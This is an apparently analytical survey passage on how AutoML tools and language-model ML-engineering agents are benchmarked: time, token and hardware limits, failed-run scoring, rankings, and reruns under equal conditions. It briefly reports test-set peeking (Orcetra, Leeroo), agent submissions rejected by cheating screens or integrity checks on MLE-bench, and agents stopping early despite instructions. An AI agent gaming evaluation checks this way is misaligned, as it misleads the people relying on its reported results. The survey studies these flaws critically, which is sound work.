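The shorter budgets hurt GAMA the most. It uses an evolutionary search, which first evaluates a population of random candidates and then combines the best of them. If time runs out during the first population, the search has been purely random. Campero Jurado and colleagues suggest this explains the result, and GAMA also had more failed runs at five minutes. But TPOT searches in a similar way, and its average rank improved. TPOT often exceeds its time limit, so its five-minute runs may have lasted considerably longer. Overruns matter more with shorter budgets because AMLB allows an hour of leeway, which is a quarter of a four-hour budget but twelve times a five-minute one.

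Five of the tools also supported early stopping, which saves time by ending a run when results no longer improve. TPOT, for example, stopped after three generations without progress. With budgets of five and ten minutes, early stopping rarely saved more than half the budget. At 60 minutes, both the savings and the effect on the models varied more. AutoGluon often saved a lot of time with equal or better results, while TPOT sometimes stopped too soon and returned a worse model. Early stopping changed little for FLAML and H2O AutoML.

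Campero Jurado and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their suggestion that early stopping often improves the models. They found no significant average effect for any type of task, and their tests are also hard to trust, since one of the averages is −244,612 on a measure that should lie between −1 and 1. In a benchmark, early stopping also means that tools run for different lengths of time, so the results no longer show what every tool can do with the same hour.

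### Time and token budgets for agents

Language-model agents need limits for the same reasons as AutoML packages, but they spend much of their time waiting for a model to reply. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) tested ten open-weight language models as agents on four Kaggle competitions with tabular data, under time limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds. The clock covers everything from reading the task to writing the submission file, but not the scoring. Apart from a small margin for the precision of the clock, any run that exceeds the limit counts as a timeout, even if it has left a valid file. Under this rule, the run in the 60-second example would fail because its fit ends at second 95, even though it already had a usable result.

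Longer budgets helped on average, but not reliably. Pinchuk compared the median scores of each model in each competition and found that 23 of the 40 series never got worse as the budget grew, while the other 17 dropped at least once. If the three scores in each series were in random order, only about one series in six would never get worse, so the trend is real. But the agents also received different instructions at different budgets, and those for 1,200 seconds told them to concentrate on XGBoost, a popular program for boosted decision trees, so the gains cannot be attributed to time alone.

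A clock-time limit also makes an agent's result depend on how fast the company serving its model returns replies. If the servers are busy and each reply takes twice as long, the agent can take fewer steps. One remedy is to limit the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, use both kinds of limit. Their agents must label between 2.6 and 5.6 million items, such as product listings, and asking a large model about each item would be far too expensive. An agent has to build something cheaper, for example by training a small model. It gets ten hours, one A100 GPU, eight processor cores, 64 GB of memory and five million weighted tokens. The cost of a call to the language model is

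$$c = t_{\text{in}} + \tfrac{1}{10}\,t_{\text{cache}} + 2\,t_{\text{out}},$$

where $t_{\text{in}}$ is the number of new input tokens, $t_{\text{cache}}$ the number of input tokens that the service has stored from earlier calls, and $t_{\text{out}}$ the number of output tokens. The weights roughly follow the cost of running a model, since writing a token is more expensive than reading one. Suppose a call has 10,000 new input tokens, 50,000 cached ones and 2,000 output tokens. It costs 10,000 + 5,000 + 4,000 = 19,000 weighted tokens, and the agent can afford 263 such calls.

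The token budget covers the agent's own reasoning and any calls it makes to label examples. Training a small model on the GPU uses time but hardly any tokens, so the agent has to manage both a time budget and a token budget. It can check how much of either remains at any moment.

Many agents managed the token budget badly. The harness stopped 21 of 60 runs at the token limit, and eight of these had not produced the required output. In one of the eight, the model GPT 5.6 Sol wrote that it should watch the budget, then started a script to label thousands of examples one call at a time and soon ran out of tokens.

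To measure the effect of the limit, Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs without enforcing it, though the agents' instructions still stated the same budget. A few scores changed a great deal. In the task of detecting AI-written text, Opus 5's average AUC rose from 0.713 to 0.929, which was better than the same model achieved by judging texts one at a time. Across all 60 runs, however, the number that fell clearly short of that one-at-a-time standard dropped only from 48 to 47, so the limit did not cause most of the poor scores.

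Models given the same token budget can cost very different amounts to run. Runs with Opus 5 cost $29.02 on average and runs with GLM 5.3 Flash cost $0.81, although their overall scores were fairly close. A limit in dollars would let each model spend the same amount, but the results would then change whenever a provider changed its prices.

### Hardware on the MLE-bench leaderboard

MLE-bench recommends 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one A10 GPU, the set-up that Chan and colleagues used in their experiments. Entrants may depart from this set-up but should report any differences. A limit would be hard to enforce because entrants run their agents on their own machines and the harness grades only the file of predictions.

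Running times on the leaderboard range from 12 to 36 hours. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on an agent of the same name, lists the hardware used for several entries.

| Agent | Language model | Virtual processors | GPU | Time limit | Medal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 12 | One V100 | 12 hours | 35.1% |
| InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | One A800 | 12 hours | 36.4% |
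| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | One A800 | 24 hours | 43.6% |
| Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | One H100 | 24 hours or $200 | 50.7% |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36 | Two RTX 4090s | 24 hours | 56.4% |
| MARS | Gemini 3 Pro | 12 | One A100 | 24 hours | 56.0% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | Two H100s | 24 hours | 62.7% |

The H100, from 2022, trains neural networks several times as fast as the V100, from 2017. None of the seven used the recommended A10. Leeroo also used test-set feedback to stop as soon as it won a medal.

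The last two rows give an idea of how much the hardware matters. MARS+ uses the same agent and language model as MARS but runs two searches at once, on more and faster processors. Its medal rate is 6.7 percentage points higher, but Chen and colleagues did not separate the effect of the parallel search from that of the better machine.

Chen and colleagues also ran three agents on identical machines with Gemini 3 Pro. AIDE won medals in 32.4% of the competitions, AIRA-dojo in 37.8% and MARS in 56.0%. The difference between AIDE and MARS is more than three times the gain from the larger machine, so hardware is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and the middle of the leaderboard. But many adjacent entries are only one or two points apart, and their order could easily change if they ran on the same machine. The comparison is not neutral, because Chen and colleagues designed MARS and chose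 the settings, but the identical hardware makes it more informative than the leaderboard.

Earlier agents made little use of extra resources. In 2024, Chan and colleagues tested the agent AIDE with the model GPT-4o on three machines. It won medals in 9.1% of competitions on the machine without a GPU, 8.7% with one A10 GPU and 10.2% with two. These differences are within the margin of error. The team read several logs from the machine with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. More time helped a little, raising the medal rate from 8.7% after 24 hours to 11.8% after 100.

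The agents of 2024 also started commands that filled the memory or the disk, and the operating system then killed the processes. They rarely accounted for how long their code would take to run. Two of the three agents in the study often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, although their instructions told them to keep improving their work for the full 24 hours.

Newer agents make better use of their time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a 24-hour limit, MARS won medals in 43.1% of the competitions, while a four-hour version won them in 28.4% at about a sixth of the cost. MARS considers running time when choosing what to try next, and it favours the faster of two solutions with similar scores. As agents become better able to use bigger machines and longer time limits, unequal hardware distorts the leaderboard more than it did in 2024.

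### Who loses under a cap

Testing every tool on the same machine can put some at a disadvantage. AMLB's machine has no GPU, so Gijsbers and colleagues left out Auto-Keras and Auto-PyTorch, two packages that search for neural networks. Both could have run on ordinary processors, but far more slowly than in normal use, and the results would have understated their performance. The benchmark still included AutoGluon and H2O AutoML, although some of their models also run faster on a GPU.

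Distributed tools also lose an advantage because AMLB runs each tool on a single computer. H2O AutoML, for example, is built on a platform that can spread its work over many. Gijsbers and colleagues call eight processors "very modest by today's standards" and expect packages with better parallelism to gain more on machines with 50 or 100 processors. AMLB's ranking therefore applies to users with an ordinary computer and may not hold for a company with a cluster.

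A short limit also hurts tools that start slowly. If a candidate takes 90 seconds to evaluate and an evolutionary search begins with 50 of them, evaluating the first population one candidate at a time takes 75 minutes. With a one-hour limit, the evolutionary part of the search never begins. With four hours, the same tool could evaluate three populations. FLAML starts with models that need little compute and moves to more demanding ones only when it estimates that they will justify the extra compute. It was designed for small budgets, and its average rank in the short-budget study improved from 5.71 at 60 minutes to 5.36 at five minutes.

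A program may need several seconds to load its libraries or prepare the GPU, whatever method it uses. This delay is trivial when the time limit is an hour but can be decisive when it is a minute. VNN-COMP, an annual contest for tools that verify neural networks, corrects for it. These tools try to prove that a network has a certain property, for example that small changes to an image never change its label, or to find a counterexample. Time limits vary by problem, and the limits within a set of problems can total at most six hours. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how the organisers run each tool on trivial networks, take its shortest time as the start-up time, and add that to the tool's time limits. If a tool needs eight seconds to start, a limit of 60 seconds becomes 68.

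VNN-COMP also deals with GPUs differently from AMLB. Entrants choose one of three types of rented machine that cost about the same:

| Machine | Virtual processors | Memory | GPU | Tools that chose it in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | One V100 | 0 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | One A10G | 10 |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None | 3 |

The contest therefore gives tools hardware of equal price rather than identical hardware. A tool that needs a GPU can have one, and a tool that runs only on CPUs gets twice as many CPUs. Under such a rule, AMLB could have included Auto-Keras and Auto-PyTorch without putting them at an obvious disadvantage.

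The three tools that chose the machine without a GPU came 9th, 11th and 12th out of 13. The machine may have held them back, or they may have been weaker tools. Ladner and colleagues did not run any tool on more than one type of machine, so the results cannot separate the two explanations. Which machines cost the same also depends on Amazon's prices, which can change from year to year. The rule does not help tools that need a cluster, because all three options are single machines with at most one GPU.

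## Uniform scoring: metrics, failed runs and rankings

After a tool's hour is up, the harness scores its predictions. The tool needs the metric in advance because the best prediction depends on it. Suppose three houses look identical in the data but sell for $100,000, $100,000 and $400,000, so a model must predict the same price for all three. Predicting the median, $100,000, gives the lowest average absolute error, while predicting the mean, $200,000, gives the lowest root mean squared error. A tool that optimises one metric and is scored on the other can lose even if its search works perfectly. H2O AutoML had this disadvantage in Balaji and Allen's study.

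For AMLB, Gijsbers and colleagues chose three metrics that are in common use and that most packages can optimise:

| Task | Metric | Definition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two classes | AUC | The chance that the model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other |
| Three or more classes | Log loss | $-\frac{1}{m}\sum_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability the model gave to the true class of row $j$ |
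| Regression | Root mean squared error | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j (\hat{y}_j - y_j)^2}$ |

Log loss and root mean squared error both penalise large mistakes heavily. Giving the true class a probability of 0.8 results in a log loss of 0.22, while giving it 0.01 results in 4.61.

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. In the *churn* task, about 70 of the 500 test customers leave. A model that gives every leaver a probability of 0.51 and every stayer 0.49 has a perfect AUC, but its probabilities add up to 246 expected leavers. A company could use this model to decide whom to call first, but not to forecast how many customers it will lose.

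### Runs that return nothing

Some runs end without any predictions to score. In *Towards Automated Machine Learning*, Truong, Walters and colleagues (2019) compared six tools on nearly 300 OpenML datasets with a 15-minute limit. They chose 15 minutes because most of the tools could finish on at least 70% of the datasets in that time. The table shows how often each tool returned nothing within the limit.

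| Tool | Two classes | Three or more classes | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-Keras | None reported | 2% | 4% |
| H2O AutoML | 8% | 21% | 11% |
| Ludwig | 4% | 24% | 24% |
| TPOT | 13% | 35% | 25% |
| auto-sklearn | 30% | 30% | 20% or 26% |
| Darwin | 26% | 51% | 56% |

(The paper gives both figures for auto-sklearn on regression.)

Truong and colleagues published these failure rates but left them out of the scores. They placed auto-sklearn near the top on tasks with three or more classes, although it had no result on 30% of the datasets. They also placed Darwin near the top on tasks with two classes, although it had no result on 26%. Gijsbers and colleagues think the comparison can't be interpreted, because a tool probably fails most often on the datasets where it is hardest to score well. They had no direct evidence of this for Truong's runs, but in AMLB's own runs, failures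 were more common on large and imbalanced datasets.

In an invented example, three tools are scored by AUC on four datasets, the last of which is large and difficult.

| Dataset | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.72 | No result | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A and C both beat B on every dataset. The tools' average scores nevertheless depend on what the harness does about the missing result:

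| Treatment of the failed run | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore it | 0.870 | **0.910** | 0.848 |
| Drop dataset 4 for all tools | 0.920 | 0.910 | **0.930** |
| Fill in the random forest's score | **0.870** | 0.853 | 0.848 |
| Fill in a constant predictor's score | **0.870** | 0.808 | 0.848 |

If the harness ignores the failure, B comes first because its average leaves out the hardest dataset. If the harness drops dataset 4 for every tool, C's poor result there no longer counts against it.

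AMLB replaces a missing score with that of a constant predictor. It ignores the input features and always predicts the average target value in the training data for regression, or the share of each class for classification. Its AUC is always 0.5.

The rule greatly changes some of AMLB's results. On the dataset *wilt*, with a one-hour limit, the package MLJAR in its most thorough mode completed only two of the ten folds. Its average on those two was 0.999, while no other tool averaged more than 0.996 over all ten. When constant predictions are used for the eight missing folds, MLJAR's average falls to 0.600.

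### Is the constant predictor too harsh?

Gijsbers and colleagues considered replacing missing scores with those of a random forest, which a package could realistically keep as a fallback. They rejected this because training the forest takes considerable time on large datasets, and a failed package would receive the forest's score without using any of its own budget. Another reason was that many packages crash too badly to switch to a fallback. In the invented example, the forest's score lifts B above C, so C would have scored better by crashing on dataset 4 than by returning its weak model.

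They admit that their rule is "very penalizing". On *churn*, the packages' average AUCs after one hour range only from 0.919 to 0.928. If the best package had failed on a single fold, its average would have dropped to 0.885, below the random forest's 0.916. One crash in ten runs can therefore affect a package's average far more than any improvement from the search.

Most failures came from exceeding the memory or time limit. Both kinds were more frequent under the four-hour limit than under the one-hour limit, perhaps because packages built larger models or kept more of them. On two small datasets, some packages failed because they split their training data carelessly and lost a whole class. MLJAR had 284 failures due to programming errors, nearly all from three bugs. The benchmark made an exception to its rule for one AutoGluon configuration because a newer release had fixed the bug responsible.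 The exception is understandable, but it makes the scoring less uniform.

Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Handling of Method Failure in Comparison Studies*, object to filling in missing scores at all. They argue that this makes sense when a true value exists but wasn't recorded, whereas a crashed run has no true value and the failure is itself the result. They want researchers to find out why each tool failed and to publish failure rates, which AMLB does. For studies meant to guide users, they recommend testing each tool together with a fallback, because an analyst whose package crashes will usually try another.

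A fallback changes what the score measures, as Wünsch and colleagues acknowledge, because the score then reflects the performance of two tools. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) recommends checking whether the conclusions change when the failed runs are left out instead. A harness would also have to count the fallback's running time towards the time limit, or AMLB's objection to the random forest would apply.

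Which rule is better depends on the user. If a company runs a package overnight without supervision, a crash leaves it with no model in the morning, and AMLB's rule comes close to reflecting that loss. An analyst who can train a random forest the same afternoon loses much less. TabArena replaces missing results with those of a default random forest, but its results are missing mainly because some models cannot handle datasets above a certain size. Erickson and colleagues wanted a baseline that was "sufficiently but not unreasonably weak".

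Wünsch and colleagues treat timeouts separately, because the researcher sets the limit and the tool might have finished with more time. This applies to Truong's study, where auto-sklearn needed two to three hours to get reasonable results in a smaller test. For AutoML packages, however, the time limit is part of the task, so a package that accepts a limit of 15 minutes and returns nothing has failed the task.

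### Average ranks and significance tests

Raw scores can be averaged in the invented example because all four are AUCs, but not across AMLB's 104 tasks, where an error in house prices may be in the thousands and an AUC is at most 1. Gijsbers and colleagues therefore fill in missing scores, average each tool's scores over the folds of each task, rank the tools on each task, and then average the ranks.

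In the example, C ranks first on three datasets and second on the fourth, for an average rank of 1.25. A averages 1.75 and B averages 3. Because ranks ignore the size of each difference, C now leads even though it beats A by only 0.01 on three datasets and loses by 0.12 on the fourth.

AMLB then applies the Friedman test, which estimates how likely such uneven ranks would be if all the tools were equally good. For the example, the probability is about 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. To find out which tools differ, AMLB follows up with the Nemenyi test. Two tools differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

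$$CD = q_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}},$$

where $k$ is the number of tools, $n$ the number of datasets and $q_\alpha$ a constant from a statistical table. With three tools and four datasets, $q_\alpha$ is 2.343 and the critical difference is 1.66. Only B and C are that far apart, so the test cannot separate A from C. With ten tools and 104 datasets, the critical difference would be about 1.33.

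Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) showed in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* that the result of comparing two tools by average rank can depend on which other tools are included. Suppose three more tools join the example, all scoring 0.65 on dataset 4 and doing worse than B on the rest. C falls to fifth place on dataset 4 and its average rank rises to 2, while A stays at 1.75 and now has the best average rank, although neither tool's scores have changed. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two tools' own scores, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the relative size of the differences.

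### Scaled scores

To show the size of differences, AMLB also scales each score so that the random forest gets 0 and the best tool on the task gets 1:

$$s_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{s - s_{\text{forest}}}{s_{\text{best}} - s_{\text{forest}}}$$

In the example, A gets 0.67 on the first three datasets and 1 on the last, while C gets 1 on the first three and −2 on the last. A's average is 0.75 and C's is 0.25, so A is ahead again. AMLB presents the scaled scores as box plots, which show the median and the spread. C's plot would show a higher median than A's, but also one very poor result.

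These plots show differences that the ranks don't. On the one-hour regression tasks, a fast configuration of AutoGluon and one of MLJAR had nearly the same average rank. AutoGluon's median was lower, but it beat the random forest much more consistently, which a cautious user might prefer.

Scaling can also exaggerate tiny differences. On the dataset *jasmine*, the random forest had an AUC of 0.888 and the best package 0.891 after one hour. LightAutoML's 0.880 becomes about −2.7 on this scale. Each tool's AUC varied between folds by much more than the differences between these scores.

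### Bradley-Terry trees and Elo ratings

An overall ranking may hide the fact that one tool is better on small tables and another on large ones. AMLB looks for such patterns with Bradley-Terry trees. The Bradley-Terry model gives each tool $i$ a strength $w_i$ and estimates the chance that it beats tool $j$ as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

The method fits these strengths to all the pairwise results and tests whether the strengths change with a property of the datasets, such as the number of rows. If they do, it splits the datasets at the value that most improves the fit and repeats the process in each group.

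For the one-hour classification tasks, the tree first split the datasets at 8,237 rows, then split the smaller ones at 1,301 columns and the larger ones at 43 columns. AutoGluon's most accurate configuration led in all four groups, but its lead was small on the 32 smaller datasets with 1,301 columns or fewer. The group of smaller datasets with more than 1,301 columns contains only five tasks. The tree counts each fold as a separate observation, which gives 50, but the folds of one dataset share most of their rows, so they provide weaker evidence than 50 independent observations would.

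TabArena uses the same model for its main ranking and converts the strengths into Elo ratings, best known from chess. It sets the default random forest at 1,000 points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In its first results, a neural network called RealMLP led with 1,569 points, though it won outright on only one of the 51 datasets. TabPFNv2, a pretrained model, won on 11 datasets, more than any other entry, but came 11th with 1,414 points. It could run on only 33 datasets, and TabArena gave it the random forest's score on the other 18.

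Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, examined this preference for consistency by adding imaginary models to a later version of the leaderboard. A model that came sixth on every dataset would have ranked first by both Elo and average rank, while one that came first on just over half of the datasets and last on the rest would have missed the top ten on four of five summary measures. Tschalzev and colleagues consider such measures suitable for AutoML packages, which people use as a safe default, but not for deciding whether a new kind of model has anything to contribute.

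### Medals on MLE-bench

MLE-bench keeps each competition's own metric, so it needs a common scale. Chan and colleagues use the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. Medal thresholds come from fixed human leaderboards, so adding a new agent cannot change an older agent's score, as it could if agents were scored by average rank.

The standard for a medal depends on how many teams entered the competition. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% earn at least bronze. With 250 to 999 teams, the top 100 do, and with 1,000 or more, the top 10% do. An agent that finishes just inside the top 20% wins a medal against 400 teams but not against 2,000. Kaggle designed these thresholds to make medals comparable, on the assumption that a larger field is harder to beat. But Gijsbers and colleagues point out that Kaggle submissions range from serious attempts to random test runs, and that many do not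 beat a simple baseline. Where scores are close together, as in the competition from May 2022, a medal can depend on the fifth decimal place.

The medal rate also discards a lot of information, because a crash, a poor model and a near miss all count as no medal. In Chan and colleagues' 2024 experiments, the agent AIDE with the model o1-preview submitted a valid file in 82.8% of attempts, beat the median human entrant in 29.4% and won a medal in 16.9%. A failed run loses an agent at most one medal, and none if it would not have won one anyway. This is much milder than AMLB's rule, under which a single crash can rank a good package below the random forest.

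### Beyond the final score

A final score cannot show which part of a package was responsible for a win. AMLB partly addresses this by letting developers run several configurations of the same package, for example with and without a component, and compare the results.

The score also doesn't show how quickly a tool improved. Two packages can have the same score after an hour even if one found its best model in the first five minutes. This matters to someone who wants to look at early results and adjust the search. Many packages cannot report their intermediate models, and saving them could use computing power that the search needs. AMLB therefore compares results only after one hour and four hours, and the two sets of results were similar overall. Truong and colleagues tried six limits from five minutes to three hours. H2O AutoML, Auto-Keras and Ludwig usually stopped improving within about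 15 minutes, but the test used only one dataset for each size range and type of task, so these times may not hold for other data.

AMLB measures prediction speed separately. Gijsbers and colleagues timed the finished models on single rows in memory and on 10,000 rows from disk, repeated each measurement ten times and took the median. Speeds differed by several orders of magnitude, and the most accurate packages tended to produce slow models. AMLB plots accuracy against speed and marks the packages that no other package beats on both. It leaves out TPOT, which needs numerical data, because converting the data could take up much of the prediction time.

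AMLB does not measure how easy a package is to use, how well it explains its models or how good its support is. Gijsbers and colleagues refer readers to surveys on these topics. Truong and colleagues, for example, list the features of 14 tools, including whether they detect column types and explain their predictions. Such a list can help a user rule out a tool, but it cannot show how well the features work.

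## How results change when conditions are made equal

Measuring the effect of equal conditions requires running the same comparison twice, first with faults in the set-up and then without them. Guilin Zhang and Kai Zhao did this with their own AutoML package, Orcetra, and reported it in *Winning by Peeking* (August 2026).

### Orcetra's lead over AutoGluon and FLAML

Orcetra consists of 1,661 lines of Python, and its developers write that "Nothing here is clever". It fits a fixed set of standard models, then spends the rest of its time trying random variations, mostly of whichever kind of model has scored best so far. It does no cross-validation and uses no knowledge from earlier datasets.

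A comparison of Orcetra, AutoGluon and FLAML used 513 OpenML datasets, with a nominal budget of 60 seconds and one random split per dataset. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties. Against FLAML alone, Orcetra won on 393 datasets and lost on 91. If the two were equally good, the probability of such a lopsided record would be about $10^{-45}$.

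A significance test shows only that Orcetra's recorded scores were consistently higher, and the set-up favoured Orcetra in two ways. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test rows and reported the best score, while AutoGluon and FLAML chose their models using only the training data and predicted the test rows once. Orcetra also ran for longer, because it checked the elapsed time only between candidates. Its median run lasted 120 seconds, compared with 62 for AutoGluon and 70 for FLAML, and its longest took 1,351 seconds.

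The harness widened the time difference by running four datasets at once on a 20-core machine, with every fit requesting all the cores. As a result, AutoGluon and FLAML trained fewer models, while Orcetra took longer.

Crowding on the machine can change how many datasets a tool wins. Zhang and Zhao later added a step to Orcetra that combines several models, and reran the 131 regression datasets. Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, even though it never chose the combined model and its scores were identical on 117 of the datasets. Its competitors did worse than before, with AutoGluon's score falling on 88 datasets and FLAML's on 59. The machine was probably busier during the second run, since Orcetra's median time on these datasets also rose, from 97 to 146 seconds. Zhang and Zhao's first analysis mixed the old and new results by mistake, which raised Orcetra's overall win rate to 61.2%.

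### The repaired comparison

For the repaired comparison, Zhang and Zhao kept the datasets, test rows, software versions and machine, but changed how Orcetra chooses its model. In a dataset of 1,000 rows with 200 reserved for testing, Orcetra originally trained each candidate on the other 800 rows and scored it on the 200 test rows. The repaired version trains each candidate on 640 of those 800 rows and scores it on the remaining 160, which serve as validation rows. It then retrains the winner on all 800 and predicts the test rows once.

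In the rerun, each of the four parallel jobs also had five cores of its own, and an outside process enforced the deadline, with a grace period. The rerun covered a random sample of 143 datasets.

| Set-up | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 59.4% | 19.6% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Repaired | 34.3% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 10.5% |

Orcetra no longer has a large lead. It now beats FLAML on 73 datasets and loses on 62, and beats AutoGluon on 68 and loses on 62. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39 and 0.66). A win rate measured on 143 datasets has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the three packages may still differ a little.

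### Test-set selection or computing time?

To find out how much of the 25-point drop came from selecting on test data, Zhang and Zhao recorded both a validation score and a test score for every candidate in the repaired runs. Only the validation score guided the search. They used the test scores afterwards to work out which model Orcetra would have reported under its old rule, so they could score the same searches in several ways on 104 datasets.

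| How Orcetra's model was chosen | Share of rows it trained on | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best test score | 64% | 37.5% | 26.0% | 27.9% |
| Best validation score | 64% | 32.7% | 27.9% | 31.7% |
| Best validation score, then retrained | 80% | 40.4% | 21.2% | 29.8% |

The top two rows of the table differ only in the selection rule, so selecting on test data accounted for 4.8 percentage points, or five datasets. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining 20 points to unequal computing time. They note that FLAML, which the crowded machine had affected most, more than doubled its share of wins after the repair. They also found that on the 63 datasets in the original comparison where Orcetra had used no more time than either competitor, its win rate was 44.4% instead of 57.1%, though these datasets were probably easier.

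Zhang and Zhao measured the effect of the selection rule and attributed most of the remaining drop to computing time. That attribution is plausible but much less certain than the drop itself, because the repair changed several things at once. The old selection rule may also have helped Orcetra more in the original runs, where it tried more candidates and trained them on 80% of the rows.

An earlier experiment also fits poorly with their explanation. Zhang and Zhao compared Orcetra and FLAML with a 30-second limit, running one dataset at a time tore­move crowding. The median times were almost equal, at 30.0 and 31.3 seconds, yet Orcetra won on 78.4% of the datasets. Its lead should have been much smaller here if unequal time had been the main cause. Zhang and Zhao accept that time can't fully explain the lead. Some of these runs still went far over the limit, and the shorter limit may have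 suited Orcetra's simple models, but the paired scores don't measure either effect.

The evidence is also limited to one small package on one machine, with a single split per dataset. AutoGluon used a medium-quality setting and lacked one of its neural networks because of a missing software library, so its scores are probably too low. Even after the repair, Orcetra's search exceeded 60 seconds on every dataset, with a median of 68 and a maximum of 185. Some figures in the paper are marked as placeholders until the corrected run finishes, so the exact numbers may change. However, the main result is more credible because the developers had no incentive to make their own package look worse.

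### MLE-bench agents on identical machines

Chen and colleagues ran AIDE, AIRA-dojo and MARS on identical machines with the same two language models, whereas the language model varies between agents on the leaderboard. They ran each agent three times with each model. Each agent had one A100 GPU and 24 hours per competition, and none could use a stored knowledge base. The table compares their results with the best leaderboard scores that Chan and colleagues list for the same agents.

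| Agent | Official leaderboard | Rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rerun with Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE | 17.1% (with o1-preview) | 23.1% | 32.4% |
| AIRA-dojo | 31.6% (with o3) | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| MARS | No entry | 43.1% | 56.0% |

On the leaderboard, AIRA-dojo is 14.5 percentage points ahead of AIDE. When both use the same model and machine, its lead is 1.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.4 with Gemini 3 Pro. Both leads could be noise, since even the larger is only about one and a half standard errors. Much of the leaderboard gap seems to come from the newer language model behind AIRA-dojo's entry. With Gemini 3 Pro, AIDE, which entered the leaderboard in 2024, scores slightly higher than AIRA-dojo's official 2025 result.

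The two agents may still differ on hard problems. With Gemini 3 Pro, they won medals at similar rates in the 22 easiest competitions (53.0% for AIDE and 56.1% for AIRA-dojo), but in the 15 hardest, AIDE's rate was 17.8% and AIRA-dojo's was 31.1%. With so few hard competitions, each medal changes the rate a lot.

MARS's lead, by contrast, is large with both language models. But in the same number of hours with Gemini 2.5 Pro, MARS cost $60.50 and AIRA-dojo $39.00, because MARS sends the language model more of its earlier work. Extra spending can't explain the whole lead, since the four-hour version of MARS cost $9.60 and still won more medals than either of the other agents did in 24 hours.

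The rerun also didn't fully exclude outside information. MARS begins each task by searching the web for suitable types of model, though Chen and colleagues don't count this search as a knowledge base.

### Why Praxist stays off the leaderboard

*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) presents Praxist, a system in which many agents work in parallel and share what they learn. Praxist won medals in 60 of MLE-bench's 75 competitions (80.0%). The top leaderboard entry scored 77.8%, but Li and colleagues decline to compare the two because leaderboard entries follow different conventions for running the agents and average several complete runs, whereas Praxist went through the benchmark once.

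For each competition, they also report Praxist's highest-scoring official attempt that passed an integrity check, rather than an average. Taking the best of several attempts can raise a medal rate. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's 2024 tests, o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1% when it had eight attempts per competition instead of one.

For a fairer comparison, Li and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the same pool of H100 GPUs with the same grader. It won 55 medals (73.3%), five fewer than Praxist. However, the two systems used different language models, and their failed checks were treated differently. On nine tasks, Li and colleagues rejected the work behind Praxist's previously best attempt and used a clean submission instead. Claude Code had no accepted score on five tasks after a screen for cheating, and these counted as no medal. This difference in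 treatment could account for Praxist's entire lead.

Li and colleagues recorded $3,054 in model costs for Praxist and the equivalent of $38,370 for Claude Code, though much of this gap may come from differences in model prices.

### How much identical runs differ

Even with the same agent, model, data and machine, results vary from run to run. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka measured this variation on one task in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026). They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked the agents to improve it. An agent could run 40 experiments, training on 100,000 flights from 2005 and checking its progress on another 100,000 from 2006. The harness then scored the delivered program by AUC on a million other flights from 2006, which no agent saw.

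The main study combined three agents (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two language models and ran each of the six combinations 52 times. The original program had an AUC of 0.7148. The table shows the results for the runs that followed the data rules.

| Agent | Language model | Mean AUC | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pi | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 |
| Hermes | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 |
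| OpenCode | DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 |
| OpenCode | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 |
| Hermes | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 |
| pi | GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 |

The best and worst means differ by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination, 0.0107. Very little of the variation between runs comes from the scoring. With a million test flights, the standard error of a score is about 0.0005, and retraining a delivered program changed its score by about 0.0002 in the runs the researchers checked. The agents wrote better programs in some runs than in others. A stricter harness would not remove this variation, but researchers can average it out with more runs.

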